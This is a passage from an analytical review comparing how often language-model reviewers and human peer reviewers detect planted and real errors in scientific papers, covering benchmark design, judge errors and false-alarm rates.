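The summary gives no detection rate for GPT-4 and doesn't say how it was prompted. Liu and Shah found that GPT-4 gave more useful answers to targeted questions, so the comparison would favour GPT-4 if the experiment told it to look for errors but asked people only for a review. We can reasonably conclude that almost all of the 79 reviews missed a flaw, but not that GPT-4 was the better reviewer.

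Choosing more confident reviewers might not have helped. According to Kim and colleagues, Shah also found that reviewers' ratings of their own confidence or expertise did not correlate with the quality of their reviews. He judged quality by criteria such as whether a review made false or unsupported claims.

### An early comparison that went too far

Liu and Shah described GPT-4's success on 7 of 13 short papers as comparable to human performance, citing the medical experiments. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025), a survey of the field, repeats the conclusion.

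However, the conditions were very different. GPT-4 had nine attempts at each short paper. All its prompts asked it to check for false claims, and one also included a worked example of an error. The *BMJ* reviewers read full trial reports once, with no such instruction. GPT-4's rate for a single response, 38%, is closer to the human figures, but the planted errors still differed between the two tests. These results don't establish whether GPT-4 did better than the reviewers, worse, or equally well.

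### What a fair comparison needs

People and models should review the same papers, some damaged and some clean, under conditions as similar as possible:

1. **Instructions.** Both write an ordinary review, or both search for errors.
2. **Material.** Both receive the same text, figures and appendices, and are expected to read the same parts. ICML 2026 required its reviewers to read the whole body of a paper but not necessarily the appendices, so an error there would be an unfair test of them.
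3. **Length.** Both have the same limit on comments. A person who makes three criticisms of a paper can't report nine errors.
4. **Matching.** The matching judge doesn't know whether a person or a model wrote the comment.
5. **Number of reviewers.** One person is compared with one run of a model, or a panel with several runs.

The last condition can change the result a good deal, because journals and conferences usually ask more than one person to review a paper. If each reviewer has a 29% chance of finding an error, three reviewers working independently have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.71³) that at least one of them finds it. That is an upper limit, since some errors are easier to find than others and reviewers will often find the same ones. A system that runs several models and pools their comments should be compared with a panel like this.

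Time is harder to equalise. Schroter's reviewers spent a little under two hours on a paper, while a model can read one in minutes and easily reread it. A tester could measure how many defects people find in two hours, and then how many they find with no time limit. The first result would describe normal reviewing, and the second would be closer to what a careful reader can find.

Whether reviewers know they are in a study seems to matter less. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* notes that the *BMJ* had asked Schroter's reviewers to take part, so they may have been more careful than usual. But Godlee included a group who didn't know they were in a study, and found no significant differences between the groups. Telling reviewers that a paper contains planted errors would probably have a much larger effect.

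Reviewers in a new human baseline would also have to work without language models. Of the ICML 2026 reviews written under a complete ban on language models, an AI-text detector classified only 52.2% as human-written. The detector may have misclassified some of the others, but more than a fifth of the reviewers surveyed under that ban admitted using a model. NeurIPS 2026 is randomly assigning volunteers to review with or without a language model. Adding a few papers with planted errors to an experiment like that would show how much the model helps reviewers find errors, provided the unassisted group did not use one.

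### Which machine results come closest?

The tests in *ProReviewer* resemble ordinary human reviewing more than most such tests do, because an error counted as detected only if a complete review mentioned it. The best system detected 27% of the errors, which is within the range of the medical reviewers.

The comparison is slightly closer for errors in conclusions. 32% of Baxt's reviewers noticed that the manuscript's conclusions didn't follow from its results, and ProReviewer caught 27% of the edits that had damaged a conclusion. But Baxt's manuscript contained 22 other errors, which may have made reviewers more suspicious of its conclusions or distracted them from the problem.

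Other AI reviewers given an ordinary request for a review varied so much that, as a group, they are neither better nor worse than people. Alharbi's two open models found 12.1% of the errors, while GPT-5.5 found 60.5% in the astrophysics papers used by Zubeldia and colleagues. They also tested two open-weight systems tuned to review machine-learning papers, which found at most 2.8% of the errors in such papers and missed nearly all of even the blatant ones.

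Litvak planted ten errors in each psychology paper, much as Schroter planted several in each medical one. Litvak's weakest system found 30% of the errors, almost the same as the average for *BMJ* reviewers. But he had chosen errors that were hard for models, and nobody knows how well psychologists would do on them.

GPT-5's 39.1% in the test by Xi and colleagues is less comparable with reviewers' rates at journals, because GPT-5 was searching only for errors. People can also do much better when that is their task. In Xu and colleagues' sample, they identified 82% of the flaws. People can therefore find more than reviewers' low detection rates at journals suggest.

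### What counts as failing?

A grader that finds 30% of the planted errors in a paper may have done as well as a typical human reviewer. Whether that is good enough depends on the job. For a conference that wants a second opinion on each paper, a 30% detection rate could be very useful if the human reviewers missed most of those errors, but nearly useless if they had already found them. An author who wants a thorough check before submitting a paper needs a much higher rate, regardless of how well human reviewers do.

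Matching the human detection rate also doesn't show that a grader reads adequately, because a person and a model can miss the same error for different reasons. We should interpret human results with the same caution, since people don't always read for content either.

*Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials. These deficiencies weren't planted, but the result suggests that people also struggle to notice missing information. So if an AI reviewer fails to ask for a missing detail, that is weak evidence that it judges papers in a fundamentally different way from a person.

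Replacing human reviewers with a model could make missed errors more harmful, even if both detect errors at the same rate. A journal's reviewers differ in skill and interests, so an error that one overlooks may be obvious to another. A single model that reviews every submission tends to miss the same kinds of errors in all of them, and authors can learn what those are.

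## Do results on planted errors carry over to real ones?

Results on planted errors carry over only roughly to real ones. Models that find many planted errors also tend to find many real ones, but a single model's detection rate can differ severalfold from one test to another. Nobody seems to have run the same graders on both kinds of error under the same rules. Planted-error tests also have known faults, some of which raise the detection rate while others lower it.

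### Some planted errors are not errors

Audits judged 82.5% of the errors sampled from Nguyen and colleagues to be valid, compared with 90.2% for Dycke and Gurevych and 98% for Xi and colleagues. The Nguyen sample contained only 40 errors, of which 2 were judged invalid and 5 ambiguous, so the true share of valid errors in the full set could be from about 68% to 91%.

Invalid planted errors can bias the detection rate in either direction. Some of those in the first audit were malformed. One edit turned 5 × 10⁻⁶ into "5 × 10⁻¹² 10⁻⁶", which a grader could easily flag. Others were claims that nothing in the paper clearly contradicted, so a grader would be right to let them pass. GPT-5.5 detected 71.6% of all the planted errors. Suppose 17.5% of them were invalid. If GPT-5.5 missed every invalid error, it detected 86.8% of the valid ones. If it flagged every invalid error, it detected 65.6%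 of the valid ones.

Any invalid edits in Dycke and Gurevych's study would dilute the average reaction to the damage. If a tenth of the edits were harmless, removing them would make the average reaction only about 11% larger, which is too little to explain why they found no significant reaction.

### Errors written by models, and errors written by authors

Language models wrote most of the planted errors, and they may write the kinds of error that other models notice. Nguyen and colleagues warn that this could make their detection rates too high. They checked whether their generator chose some passages more often than others, and found that it chose 44% of the longest equations but only 22% of the shortest. This check did not test whether the errors resemble human mistakes.

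The evidence on whether models find their own errors more easily is mixed. In the test by Tu and colleagues, GPT-5 found its own errors about twice as often as those of GLM-4.6. Zubeldia and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to plant errors in astrophysics papers and Gemini 3.1 Pro for machine-learning papers. With the full structured prompt, the share of errors found was higher in machine learning than in astrophysics by 20 percentage points for GPT-5.5, 19 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 14 for Gemini. Gemini's gap was the smallest of the three, although it should have been the largest if Gemini found its own errors more easily.

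Planted errors differ from real ones in a more basic way, even when people write them. The tester changes part of a sound paper, so the rest often still contains the correct version. An author who makes a real mistake usually believes it and builds on it, so the rest of the paper may agree with the mistake. A grader that only compares passages could find many planted errors and still miss real mistakes of this kind.

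*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes a mathematics paper whose authors withdrew it because of a gap in its central argument. OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro criticised only Section 3, the one part the gap did not affect, and their criticisms were wrong.

Planted errors may also come in different proportions from real ones. Litvak considers the most important limitation of his test to be that nobody knows how well its errors represent those in real papers. The mixture can change the detection rate considerably. GPT-5.5 found 85.2% of the experimental errors planted by Nguyen and colleagues and 47.3% of the local mathematical edits. At those rates, it would detect 77.6% of a set with four experimental errors for every mathematical one, and 54.9% of a set with the opposite mixture.

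### Papers that the grader remembers

A model can find a planted error more easily if it has memorized the original paper, and it might find a real error because it has memorized the retraction notice that names it.

Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, tested models on papers that authors had withdrawn from arXiv. They turned off web search so that the models couldn't look up the withdrawal notices. They argue that models are unlikely to memorise individual papers, because developers train them on enormous collections and repeat each document only a few times. They base this argument on other research and did not measure whether the models had memorised the papers they tested.

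The papers used by Zubeldia and colleagues were all newer than the models' cut-off dates, and GPT-5.5 still found up to 81.1% of the planted errors, so a high detection rate doesn't require memory of the paper. A tester could measure the effect of memory by planting the same types of error in papers from before and after a model's cut-off date.

### When the matching judge is wrong

Alharbi agreed with his matching judge on 58 of 63 verdicts (92.1%), but he doesn't say whether the five disagreements concerned detections or misses. The distinction matters because detections made up roughly half of the sample but only 12.1% of the verdicts under the ordinary prompt in the full experiment. The true detection rate under that prompt would be about 10% if all five were false detections, and about 26% if all five were detections the judge overlooked. The second correction is larger because the full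 experiment had many more misses than detections.

A tester can correct for this after measuring both kinds of mistake. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, did so for a judge that decided whether two reviewers had made the same criticism. On pairs that people had labelled, it accepted 87.1% of the true matches and wrongly accepted 3.2% of the others. The correction is:

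corrected rate = (observed rate − 0.032) / (0.871 − 0.032)

Correcting for this judge's errors would lower an observed detection rate of 12.1% to 10.6% and raise one of 71.6% to 81.5%. The judge can therefore make a weak grader look better than it is and a strong one look worse.

Matching a model's complaint to the known error is harder when the error is real, because the answer key is often a short retraction notice instead of the exact edit. In Zhang and Abernethy's test, two judges graded the same output from o3. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged that o3 had found the error in 80.4% of the papers, while o3 itself put the figure at 50.2%. In one case, the notice placed the error in equation 13, and Gemini accepted a complaint about an unnumbered equation on the assumption that the two were the same. The published rate counts only detections that both judges accepted.

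### How often are the complaints wrong?

Most benchmarks don't measure false alarms. Zubeldia and colleagues compared 11 earlier review systems and benchmarks and credited only one, by Dycke and Gurevych, with fully controlling for false alarms.

Zubeldia and colleagues found that on their own clean copies, fewer than 10% of most systems' complaints were clearly false. But across the frontier systems, 30% of complaints about mathematics were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of complaints about general issues.

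These rates probably understate the share of false complaints in whole reviews. A model selected only the clear complaints for checking, and the rates count a complaint as false only if the checks clearly rejected it. The 3% also depends on verdicts about general complaints, and the judges agreed much less on those than on planted errors.

The share of complaints that are false can also rise while the number of false complaints falls. With the full structured prompt, GPT-5.5's false complaints about the machine-learning papers fell from 12 to 9, but its total complaints fell from 131 to 69, so the false share rose from 9% to 13%.

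#### Downvotes on a public tool

Nguyen and colleagues studied false alarms in ordinary use. They put OpenAIReview online with Claude Opus 4.6 and analysed 1,360 reviews of 1,100 papers. Users saw 27,587 comments and voted on 690 of them, with 407 votes up and 283 down. A language model then judged the likely reason for each downvote:

| Likely reason for the downvote | Comments | Share of downvoted comments |
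|---|---|---|
| False positive | 109 | 38.5% |
| Correct, but the author dismissed it | 63 | 22.3% |
| Trivial point | 49 | 17.3% |
| Unreasonable request for detail | 43 | 15.2% |
| Error in converting the file | 18 | 6.4% |
| Unclear | 1 | 0.4% |

The 38.5% covers only comments that users disliked, so it is not a false-alarm rate. The same 109 comments are 15.8% of those that received a vote and 0.4% of all those shown. These aren't false-alarm rates either, because nobody checked the 97.5% of comments without a vote, and users may have upvoted some convincing false alarms. Calculating a false-alarm rate would also require the number of sound passages that the tool did not flag.

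The classification seems fairly reliable, since the researchers agreed with 23 of the 26 labels they checked. But users didn't give reasons for their downvotes, so the model inferred them from the comments and papers. One upload accounted for 41 of the downvotes, and without it the share of false positives falls to 33.9%.

People may find a tool useful even if many of its comments are wrong. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed authors who had used the tool (PAT) before submitting papers to two computer science conferences. More than 90% of respondents at each conference called the feedback mostly or very helpful, but only 55.8% at one and 64.8% at the other called it mostly or entirely grounded in fact. Authors who liked the tool may have been more likely to reply.

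#### Experts who checked the complaints

Kim and colleagues provide the best evidence on how often AI reviewers' complaints are correct. Forty-five scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals, with each scientist assigned papers in a subfield they knew. The criticisms came from the journals' own human reviewers and from three AI reviewers, which could also read the supplementary files and any code. The experts judged this share of the criticisms to be correct:

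| Reviewer | Correct criticisms |
|---|---|
| Top-rated human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% |
| Lowest-rated human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% |

About 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms had no counterpart in the human reviews, but 81.8% of these were still correct. Each AI reviewer could make at most five criticisms, which may have helped it avoid doubtful ones.

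A second scientist rated 908 of the criticisms and disagreed with the first about the correctness of 14.2% of them. That rate is close to the share of AI criticisms judged incorrect, so individual verdicts are uncertain. We also can't calculate a detection rate from the study, because nobody knows every fault in the 82 papers.

### Errors that nobody planted

Measuring detection of real errors requires papers whose errors have already been confirmed. Son and colleagues built such a benchmark, called SPOT, from papers published since 2024. They collected criticisms from PubPeer, a site where readers discuss published papers, and notices from withdrawn papers. They kept only errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged, which left 91 errors in 83 papers. The authors corrected 59 of these errors and retracted papers over the other 32.

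The best model, o3, found an average of 21.1% of the 91 errors, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 10.1%. The types of error partly explain why o3 found so few. In four attempts, it found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs, but none of the 27 duplicated figures. Most planted-error tests contain no duplicated figures.

Of o3's complaints, 6.1% matched a listed error. Son and colleagues call this its precision, but it is a lower limit on the true precision, because they counted every other complaint as false. The benchmark has about 1.1 listed errors per paper, so a reviewer whose five complaints per paper were all genuine and included every listed error would have a measured precision of 22%. Experts examined the models' complaints about two papers and found one genuine error missing from the list, a wrong unit. Two papers are too few to show that the lists are nearly complete.

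Zhang and Abernethy used 245 withdrawn papers, about half of them in mathematics. They kept papers whose retraction notices identified the error clearly and whose error a reader could probably detect from the paper alone. The models could report up to five problems:

| Model | Papers in which it found the author's error | Complaints that both judges accepted |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 48.2% | 29.5% |
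| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2% | 35.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.4% | 23.3% |
| o4-mini | 38.0% | 26.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% | 36.4% |

The last column is much less reliable than the expert ratings, because the judges were models and had no list of correct complaints. For o3, the figure was 55.0% with one judge and 36.9% with the other.

*Beyond Imitation* (2026) points out that both benchmarks used prompts designed to extract errors and did not test complete review systems. Their rates therefore show which errors the models can find when asked, not which ones they would mention in an ordinary review.

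Jayaram and colleagues later tested newer systems on 29 of SPOT's errors, all in the equations or proofs of mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them with a single prompt. PAT, which divides a paper into sections and uses more computing time on the difficult ones, found 89.7% with the same model. The researchers compare these results with o3's 21.1%, but that figure covers every type of error in SPOT and was measured with stricter matching. On equations and proofs alone, o3 had already found 62.6% in four attempts. Comparing PAT with the single prompt is fairer, although it doesn't account for false alarms.

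#### Mistakes in published AI papers

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon et al., 2025) looked for previously unknown errors in 2,500 published AI papers. Its checker uses GPT-5 first to list objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or calculations, and then to remove false alarms. It found an average of 4.7 apparent mistakes per paper.

The researchers checked 316 of these complaints and confirmed 263 (83.2%). That is close to the results for criticisms of *Nature*-family papers. It is far above SPOT's 6.1%, mainly because any genuine mistake counted as correct. But the checkers had helped build the tool. They also sampled only papers in which it had reported at least one potentially serious mistake, so its precision on other papers may differ.

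They then planted 90 errors in copies of five papers by team members, and the checker found 60.0% of them. They conclude that published papers probably contain more mistakes than the checker reports. If the 83.2% and 60.0% rates applied to all 2,500 papers, the average paper would contain about 6.5 mistakes (4.66 × 0.832 / 0.600). This estimate is right only if the checker finds real mistakes as often as planted ones. If it finds only 30% of real mistakes, the average would be about 13.

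A model that claims nearly every paper contains an error may often be correct. Bianchi's checker flagged 99.2% of papers, and most of the complaints that people checked were right. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), Gemma 3 27B similarly claimed to find "clear errors" in almost all of the journal articles it read. A yes-or-no verdict on a whole paper is weak evidence of a false alarm unless someone examines the errors behind it.

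### Do the rates and rankings agree?

A few models appear in tests of both kinds:

| Model | Planted errors found | Real errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, with figures | 6%, or 16% when told to cross-check (Alharbi) | 0.4% (Son and colleagues) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.8% (Xi and colleagues), 53.8% (Tu and colleagues) | 10.1% (Son and colleagues), 39.2% (Zhang and Abernethy) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, mathematics only | 45.2% and 62.2% with the full structured prompt (Zubeldia and colleagues) | 55.2% (Jayaram and colleagues) |

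Qwen did much worse on real errors than on planted ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did similarly on both. Gemini 2.5 Pro's detection rates differ as much between two tests of the same kind as between planted and real errors. So no fixed adjustment converts a detection rate for planted errors into one for real errors. Detection rates also depend on the prompt. When Zubeldia and colleagues asked only for a referee report, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 2.4% of the planted mathematical errors in astrophysics and 11.1% in machine learning.

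One finding that does carry over to real errors is that models can do worse when they receive figures as well as text. Alharbi's Qwen reviewer found fewer planted errors with the figures than with the text alone. The same model found none of SPOT's 48 real text-based errors with the figures and 4.7% without them. Most other models in SPOT also did better without figures, although o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse.

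The rankings on planted and real errors agree best on first place. OpenAI's models came first in both tests on known real errors and in most of the planted-error tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Xi and colleagues had dropped from their planted-error test, also did badly on real errors. The order below first place is less stable. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet on real errors, while the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 narrowly beat it on planted ones. Most of the models differ from test to test, so these results can't give a proper correlation between the two rankings.

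Rankings may also change when a test measures more than detection. PeerReview Bench, Kim and colleagues' automated version of their expert assessment, applies the experts' criteria for correctness, significance and evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 50.5% on it, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 48.5% and GPT-5.4 41.4%. In the planted-error tests by Nguyen and colleagues and Zubeldia and colleagues, the newer GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7. The difference may be due to the newer GPT model, but it is also possible that the model that finds the most errors doesn't write the most useful criticisms.
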